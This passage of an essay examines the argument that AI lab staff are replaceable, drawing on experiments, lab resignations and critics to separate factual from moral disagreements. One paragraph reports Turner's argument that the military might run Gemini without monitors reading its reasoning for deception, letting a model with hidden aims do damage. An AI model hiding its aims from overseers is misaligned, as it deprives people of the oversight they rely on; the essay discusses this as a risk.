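Falk and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that your choice decides whether the mice live, and let *c* be how much you mind their deaths, with the value of €10 counted as 1. If you take the money, the mice certainly die and you end up with 1 − *c*. If you refuse, you get no money and the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so you can expect −(1 − *p*) × *c*. Taking the money is at least as good for you if

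*c* ≤ 1 ÷ *p*

Someone who would need €50 to let the mice die if the decision were hers alone has a *c* of 5. She should take €10 once her chance of deciding the result is 20% or less, even if she cares about the mice just as much as before.

This kind of reasoning can spread through a group. People who hardly mind the deaths take the money, which makes everyone else's choice less likely to change the result, so people who mind slightly more take it too. Nearly 59% of participants took the money in the groups. From participants' choices and beliefs, the researchers estimated that only about 9% would have let all eight mice die for €10 if deciding alone, and that the average person minded the eight deaths as much as losing about €71. These estimates assume that people who care more about mice are no more likely to expect others to refuse, which is doubtful because people often expect others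 to be like themselves.

The participants don't seem to have convinced themselves that they were powerless. Half of those in the mouse groups put the chance that the other seven would all refuse at more than 10%, but the actual chance was about 0.2%. In the charity experiment, observers who had no part in the choice and were paid for accuracy made much the same guesses as the participants. If people had known how little their refusal would achieve, more of them would probably have taken the money.

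This is a little awkward for critics of the labs, who might expect people to exaggerate how replaceable they are. But a true claim can still be an excuse. For example, a man with a cold may give it as his reason for missing a party he would have skipped anyway.

Most of the people who took the money in groups may have been willing to take it alone. If 46.0% would have done so, the thought that others would do it explains only the extra 12.6 percentage points, or about one in five of those who took the money. In the charity experiment, it was about one in three. The figure for the mouse experiment may be too low, because the groups had eight mice to lose instead of one. Even so, an engineer who says that someone else would do her job should ask herself whether she would leave if she knew nobody else would do it.

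### Whether a social norm blocks the excuse

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people are more willing to take a selfish action when another participant can take it if they don't. People did not use the excuse that someone else would do it when the action was immoral under a social norm, meaning a shared view of how people ought to behave. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place.

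The mouse experiment seems to contradict this, but the results may be compatible. Killing a healthy animal for €10 sounds like something a norm would forbid, yet nearly half the participants did it when deciding alone, so the norm can't have been very strong. Keeping €10 instead of giving it to charity is hardly taboo either. One experiment on norms is weak evidence, though, and Romagnoli and her co-authors found that changes in social norms did not explain why restraint collapsed in their markets.

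If Bartling and Özdemir are right, critics of the labs could change what researchers do without changing their minds about the race. Frontier labs are currently prestigious employers, so an engineer can tell her friends that somebody else would take the job and expect them to accept that. If most of them thought that training these models was shameful, the same remark might sound like a poor excuse, and she could turn the job down while still believing that she was completely replaceable.

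The excuse may also weaken the norm against the behaviour it excuses. Danzer and Holzmann studied the excuse among consumers and found that it affected how common and how socially acceptable people thought selfish behaviour was. It also made such behaviour feel less wrong. Lab leaders who say publicly that others would build the technology anyway may make it easier for their staff to think the same way about their own jobs. An open letter can have the opposite effect. An engineer who thought her colleagues had no qualms might reconsider after more than a thousand of them signed the July letter about pacing AI.

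But the first people to leave because of stigma may be those who care most about what others think of them, and they may also be the most careful. If critics shame everyone at a lab equally, they could drive out the person who checks whether a model is safe and leave her job to someone who doesn't mind being disliked. Critics would do better to target particular jobs, such as pretraining, or particular decisions, such as releasing a model that failed its tests.

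The fact that stigma works doesn't make it deserved. People have stigmatized plenty of harmless things, including divorce. If a careful engineer lowers the risk by joining a lab, a norm that keeps her out makes everyone less safe. Critics still need a moral argument to justify stigmatizing the work.

Falk and colleagues instead recommend that organisations make individuals clearly responsible for what they do. A lab could name the person who approves each release and publish her reasons. She could no longer think of herself as one of eight people sharing a decision, and might find it harder to approve a model she was worried about.

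### How far the results apply to AI staff

The stakes in these experiments were much lower than those of an AI career. Participants had only €10 to gain, and the worst possible outcome was the death of some mice or the loss of a donation. Higher stakes could make people more or less willing to take part, since a lab pays much more but the possible harm is also far greater. The participants also chose anonymously and collected their money in sealed envelopes. An AI researcher's employer is usually public knowledge, so shame may affect her more.

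Replacement was also more complete in these experiments than it usually is at a lab. Once one person in a group had taken the money, a second person could take it without killing any more mice. An extra engineer usually speeds up the work, even if the lab would sometimes have hired someone else for her post. So the excuse was stronger for many of the participants than it is for most capabilities staff. An engineer who reasons like a student whose turn came after somebody had destroyed the donation is treating a disaster that may never happen as if it already had.

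Participants in the experiments also couldn't claim to be more careful than a replacement, because the mouse would die whoever took the €10. Founders and safety researchers, however, say that the outcome depends on who does the work, and governments tend to defend arms sales the same way. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would do so with "nothing like the same compunctions". An experiment on this version of the excuse would need replacements who behaved worse. It could then measure whether people take the job more often when the replacement is worse, and whether they exaggerate the difference.

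Many AI staff also think that their work will do good, whereas the students who let mice die were doing it for €10.

The experimenters revealed only afterwards that laboratories had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable, and would normally have gassed them all. Every mouse that survived did so because of the experiment. A participant who took the money could truthfully have said that the mouse would have died anyway if nobody had run the study, but that would have been a poor defence, because by the time she chose, she could save it. Likewise, an engineer needs to know what she can still change. She can't excuse herself just by showing that AI would have been dangerous if she had never been born.

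The experiments don't show that the replaceability argument is false. Most people who took the money in the groups were right that the mice would die whatever they did. The experiments also don't show why any particular researcher works at a lab, because they compare groups of people and can't identify which individuals would have refused if the choice had been theirs alone. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

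## Which public disagreements are about facts and which about morals

When one researcher resigns from a frontier lab and a colleague stays, they may disagree about what is right, or only about what will happen. Three questions help to tell these apart. Would the person still object to the work, or still do it, if

- nobody else would build the technology,
- every rival were equally careful, or
- a worse rival were certain to win otherwise?

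Suppose two engineers turn down jobs at the most careful lab. One would accept if she were certain a reckless company would otherwise win, so her refusal depends on facts about the race. The other would refuse even then, which suggests he is following a moral rule.

Refusing every time suggests that a person is relying on a moral rule but doesn't prove it, because the questions vary only the race. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everybody whoever builds it would also refuse every time, and so would someone who thinks this particular lab is badly run. We should therefore ask whether some other fact would change the person's answers, such as a reliable method of making AI safe. If no fact would, the person is relying on a moral rule.

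Someone who would *build* AI in all three cases may expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, so he needn't be following a rule either.

Hardly anyone has answered these questions in public, so most of the answers below are inferences from what people said about other subjects and what they later did.

### Why people left

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and, with Ilya Sutskever, led the team meant to find ways to control superintelligence. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The Decoder reported that his team sometimes had to fight for computing power. He called building machines smarter than humans "inherently dangerous", but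 later that month he joined Anthropic, which was also trying to build them. A rule against taking part would have kept him out of both companies, so his complaint was probably about how OpenAI was doing the work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had quit a month earlier. He explains in his forum profile that he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. According to The Decoder, he and a former colleague wrote in a letter about a California safety bill, which OpenAI opposed, that they had joined OpenAI to make its AI safe and left because they no longer trusted the company.

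Kokotajlo also told TIME that "a sane civilization" would not be creating this technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe. Someone can hold this view without accepting a moral rule against building the technology. Anthropic says something very similar about a wiser civilization in Claude's constitution, and it is still building. People can agree that the world should wait but disagree about what one company should do while others keep building.

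Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, announced his departure in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the industry is stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", because even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up. The labs describe the race in almost exactly the same way when they explain why they can't stop. Adler's objection seems to rest on facts about the race, since the pressure he describes would disappear if there were no rivals, or if they were all careful.

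Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. He had led its safeguards research team since the team was created in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. His work there included defences against bioterrorists who use AI. A commentary carried by NDTV calls him the company's "safety chief", and NDTV also ran an article titled *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Both descriptions are misleading, because he led only one team.

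Sharma warned in his letter that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", The American Bazaar reported. He planned to move back to Britain, write, and study poetry. None of this shows whether he thought Anthropic was breaking a moral rule, falling short of its own standards, or just no longer the right place for him.

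#### The Google resignations

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner had spent months trying to prevent this. He wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Google could have offered instead, and sent them to Demis Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. Turner says the staff never evaluated them.

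Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. This nearly answers the third question, yet he still wasn't willing to stay. He also had little reason to think his resignation would change Google's mind. He was one of hundreds of research scientists there, and at the start of his campaign he had judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, though it might care about losing a few stars.

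Some of his complaints are factual. He thinks Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown more independence earlier. He also doubts that concerned staff achieve much by keeping "a seat at the table", since they got no binding restrictions into this contract.

Several other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software. Business Today (2026) reported that he told colleagues he was a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. His reason was very clearly about avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing, since he talked about what he would do rather than what the Pentagon would end up with.

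IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his job after the deal. Business Today reported that he was also leaving, but Turner, writing about a month later, described him as a current employee. If Turner is right, Kirsch and Mayrhofer felt much the same about the contract but made different decisions.

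### What the critics object to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, described the replaceability argument in an essay for TIME in March 2023. He wrote that many researchers expected a catastrophe, though more said so in private than in public, and that they kept working because they thought others would continue even if they quit. Yudkowsky called this "a stupid state of affairs", but he didn't dispute the researchers' prediction. He concluded that the rest of humanity should step in.

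Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, they say they don't think any team could build superintelligence with anything like modern methods without causing a catastrophe. They consider the more cautious companies "still reckless". If they are right, a lab's care does very little to offset the harm of speeding up the race. They would object to the lab's work whatever its rivals were like, but their reason is a belief about the technology.

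Another writer with this outlook, who always advises software engineers against frontier lab jobs, says the fact that would matter is whether outsiders had produced a manual for flawless alignment. The writer thinks Anthropic's capabilities staff could probably use such a manual, although some other lab would still cut corners. Without it, the writer expects even a lab that tried very hard to kill everyone.

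Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco in September 2025. He said that none of the AI companies "have a right to do what they're doing" because they were consciously endangering his life and his family's (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Another activist, Michaël Trazzi, then started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind.

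If no company has the right to endanger people, a careful one doesn't either, so it makes sense to protest even outside the lab with the best reputation for safety. One supporter also suggested a practical reason, that Anthropic's staff care more about safety and so a starving man at the entrance would cause more argument inside.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group Pause AI US, called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" when he joined Anthropic. She has written that people who help the labs should be ashamed of their complicity, and that she won't be friends with anyone who works for one.

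### The three questions applied

The first table covers people who object and asks whether they would still do so in each case.

| Who objects | What they said | Nobody else would build it | Every rival equally careful | Worse rival certain to win | What the objection rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Safety took "a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Facts about OpenAI |
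| Kokotajlo | He no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Facts about OpenAI |
| Adler | The labs are in "a really bad equilibrium" | Probably not | Probably not | Unknown | Facts about the race |
| Sharma | It is hard to let values govern actions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undetermined |
| Coxon | No private company should launch this "hubristic gamble" | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Mixed |
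| Turner | Google should not supply AI for unrestricted military use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly a moral rule about one use |
| Mayrhofer | He will not work for militaries in offensive wars | Yes | Yes | Yes | A moral rule about one use |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No team can do this safely with modern methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Facts about the technology |
| Elmore | Lab staff should be ashamed of their complicity | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mixed |
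| Reichstadter | No company has "a right" to endanger his family | Yes | Yes | Probably | A moral rule |

Coxon's third answer is "perhaps not" because he allowed that rushing alignment might be justified if there is no better path. Someone could be confident that no better path exists if a worse rival were certain to win.

The second table shows whether people who have worked on frontier AI would still do so. It includes an Anthropic capabilities researcher who explained his job in a forum discussion. He thought his work there reduced the risk of extinction, but gave a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake". He also thought the same work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world.

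| Who takes part | Reason given | Nobody else would build it | Every rival equally careful | Worse rival certain to win | What the reason rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (2015) | AI is coming, so someone other than Google should be first | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Facts about the race |
| Musk | Other labs ignore the danger | Unknown | Probably not | Yes | Facts about rivals |
| Amodei | Stopping is infeasible, and undesirable too | Probably | Probably | Yes | Mixed: the race and the benefits |
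| Karnofsky | Some rivals would exploit a pause | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Facts about rivals |
| Carlsmith, on building superintelligence | Only the threat of others building it could justify this | No | Probably not | Yes | Facts about the race |
| Marks | His safety research may prevent extinction | Probably | Probably | Yes | Facts about his own work |
| Hubinger | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undetermined |
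| Hinton | He expected AI to be mainly good | Probably | Probably | Probably | What he knew at the time |
| Anthropic capabilities researcher | His work lowers the risk | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Facts about Anthropic and its rivals |

Among the objectors, only Reichstadter clearly relies on a moral rule against building the technology itself. Turner and Mayrhofer rely on narrower rules, and most of the others would probably change their minds if their beliefs about a company, the race or the technology changed. Those who work on frontier AI cite facts almost exclusively. They rarely defend the moral premise that makes those facts matter, which is that one may take part if the outcome is no worse as a result.

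The people who left answered the third question least often, though the replaceability argument depends on it most. Leike and Kokotajlo said they had stopped trusting OpenAI, but neither said in the statements above whether he would have stayed if he had been sure a worse company would overtake it. Asking this would help an interviewer find out what a departing researcher objects to.

### Calling it forbidden and arguing that it does harm

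Elmore is hard to classify because she uses the language of betrayal but also argues from consequences. She has written that people who think they can influence a lab's agenda from within are deluded, which is a factual claim. If that is her main reason, she should be less critical of a researcher who could prove they had made a lab much safer.

But people often give arguments that their own views don't depend on. A vegetarian whose father doesn't care about pigs may tell him that bacon is bad for his heart, but she wouldn't start eating it if doctors changed their advice. Elmore may be using the argument most likely to persuade people who judge jobs by their results. Her refusal to be friends with anyone at a lab, even someone doing safety work, suggests that she wouldn't soften her view much if that argument turned out to be wrong.

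Ben, who compared frontier AI to a doomsday machine, is a different sort of hard case because he justifies his rule against building one by the results of following it. His position therefore depends on facts about how well people reason when the stakes are high. Good evidence that people can be trusted to make exceptions for themselves might change his mind, but a new forecast about the race wouldn't.

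Other critics do not claim that the work is forbidden. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that even safety researchers at the big labs do harm "on expectation", partly because their methods help companies turn models into products. In the LessWrong thread that Samin started, one critic told readers not to advance capabilities at Anthropic but had no strong view about alignment work there, which a rule against joining the project at all would also forbid.

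Somebody in that thread replied that critics should separate whether Anthropic's capabilities work makes humanity more likely to survive from whether the people there care about that. He was sure they cared, since money would be no use to them if AI killed them, but he wasn't sure the work helped and suspected they weren't either. Much of the anger in these arguments is about sincerity, but settling that wouldn't settle whether the work is right, because a lab's sincerity doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the risk.

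### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). This doesn't imply that he thought working there was wrong. A civil servant who resigns to criticise a policy may think her former colleagues should stay.

People who leave for this reason are judging where they are most useful. Hinton was already famous, so many people would listen to a warning from him, and at 75 he probably had less research ahead of him than a younger scientist. A little-known engineer might decide to stay on the same grounds, because few people would listen to her and she might be able to fix something.

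Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost trust in it. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement clause when he resigned, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. The refusal is good evidence that he cared about telling the public what he knew, but not that he thought nobody should build AI.

### Objecting to one use

Someone could share Turner's objection without sharing Reichstadter's, or the other way round. Turner objected to supplying models that the military might use to kill people on purpose or to monitor a whole population. His proposed terms would have allowed missile defence, and he didn't think Google should refuse all classified work. Reichstadter objects to the danger that a model might kill everyone by accident.

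Many moral views treat building weapons differently from building general AI models, because they judge intended killing more harshly than a risk of killing. A researcher could therefore refuse to work on weapons under any circumstances and still weigh harms and benefits when deciding whether to help build a general model. Someone who worries only about extinction could reasonably accept a weapons contract if the money and influence helped a careful lab stay ahead.

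Turner did connect the two dangers. He argued that the military would run Gemini on isolated networks, probably without trained people reading the model's reasoning for signs of deception. A model with hidden aims would then have a better chance of doing enormous damage. This argument is factual, and Google could answer it by training military staff to monitor the model, but that wouldn't resolve his complaint about autonomous weapons.

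### A moral disagreement that the questions miss

Two people can agree on every fact about AI, reject all moral rules against taking part, and still disagree because one cares more about people who don't exist yet. In the forum discussion with the Anthropic researcher, one participant argued that the case for slowing down gets much weaker for anyone who ignores future generations, though he thought it unreasonable to ignore them.

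Whether someone counts future people affects how long a delay in AI they should accept. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should then accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, and a 20-year delay only if it lowers the risk by about 15 points. Someone who also counts the billions of people who might live in later centuries would accept the 20-year delay for a far smaller reduction.

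Both sides should agree to a short delay if it helps as much as Amodei expects. Both should think two extra years are worth it if they would lower the risk by even two percentage points. The disagreement matters more to people who want a long or indefinite pause. It may also help explain why some builders would continue even if they had no rivals.

### Who shares the facts and who shares the morals

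The Anthropic capabilities researcher and one of his critics share a moral view but disagree about the facts. The critic argued that the AI industry is worse than the tobacco industry, because tobacco kills about eight million people a year and superintelligence could kill eight billion. The researcher agreed that taking a typical lab job while holding all of the critic's beliefs about the danger would be a worse moral failure than working for a tobacco company, but he didn't hold those beliefs. They still disagreed about how much to blame people who never examine the arguments properly, which the researcher considered a common human failing.

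Amodei shares at least one moral view with Yudkowsky and Soares. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and they believe nobody can build superintelligence safely with methods like today's. If they convinced him of that, he would by his own account have to stop, or at least wait for better methods, even if they made no argument about complicity or clean hands.

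Some factual disagreements are narrower than this. Another forum critic thought that a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under anybody else's. But because Anthropic adds competition, his median guess was that it still does 75 units of harm for each dollar, compared with 100 for an average AI company. He and Anthropic's defenders agree that it is the safer lab but disagree about whether its care makes up for speeding up the race.

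Ben and Neel are the best example of a disagreement about morals. They did differ on one important factual question, whether closing Anthropic would shock the other labs. Ben thought it would and Neel didn't, but Ben said that settling this wouldn't change either one's mind. He also granted that joining the race might seem to have better consequences, but said it would still be wrong.

Turner and Google's leaders, who were looking at the same contract, are another such pair, at least in part. Turner says Google now decides such cases by asking whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. He objects that this isn't a principle, which he sees as something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He left about three months after the deal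 became public, but he hasn't said publicly that the deal was the reason.

Carlsmith and Reichstadter seem to agree that AI could kill everyone and that no company has the right to take that risk. Carlsmith nevertheless judges whether he may work for such a company by the likely results, while Reichstadter wants the company to stop. They may also disagree about some facts, such as whether negotiations could halt the race.

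Two people can agree about the danger and make different choices without having different morals. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and then kept his job, but he might think that his own safety research helps, or that a slowdown is less likely than Coxon believes. Either would be a factual reason to stay.

### Whose statements the public hears

Counting the rows of these tables is a poor way to estimate what AI staff think, because the people in them chose to speak and many others had reasons not to. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but colleagues who still own shares in the company do, and this may affect what they say.

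The sample includes especially few capabilities staff who intend to stay. They need the replaceability argument most, but the current employees who answered Coxon under their own names were mostly safety researchers. Besides Hubinger and Marks, they included Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. The only current capabilities employee in the tables made his case in a forum comment.

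People who leave quietly are missing from the public disagreement too. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI after Leike and Sutskever, including the co-founder John Schulman, but a departure alone doesn't show why someone left. People who never join a lab have no resignation to announce. One machine learning expert wrote in a forum discussion that he had decided about ten years earlier not to advance capabilities. He thought hundreds of others might easily have avoided AI companies for similar reasons, though the companies might have wanted to hire only ten of them.

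Differences in who speaks publicly could easily distort the apparent balance between factual and moral disagreements. Suppose 20 people leave a lab because they no longer trust its managers, and another 20 because they think the work is wrong. If half of the first group explain why publicly, but only a tenth of the second do, the public hears ten factual complaints and two moral ones. The bias could also run the other way, since someone who thinks the work is wrong may feel a stronger duty to say so.

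The press and social media then select again. Leike's post got 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million in two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Coxon spoke after Americans had turned against data centres. He also mentions the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he is right.

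Surveys avoid some of these problems, but the available ones cover a different question. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey that Nolan cites, machine learning researchers estimated how likely a catastrophe was. Somebody who answers 5% might refuse to work at a lab, work there to reduce the risk, or think the benefits are worth the risk.

In a survey of users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, 13% said nobody should ever build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or AI crossed some threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI development in a safe American lab. Most of the respondents aren't AI researchers, and even someone who thinks nobody should ever build AGI could take a job at a lab to make it less dangerous.

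A better survey would let lab staff answer the three questions anonymously and report the answers of capabilities and safety staff separately. It should also ask whether each person would stay if their work turned out to make no difference to the risk, since someone who would stay isn't there because of the race.
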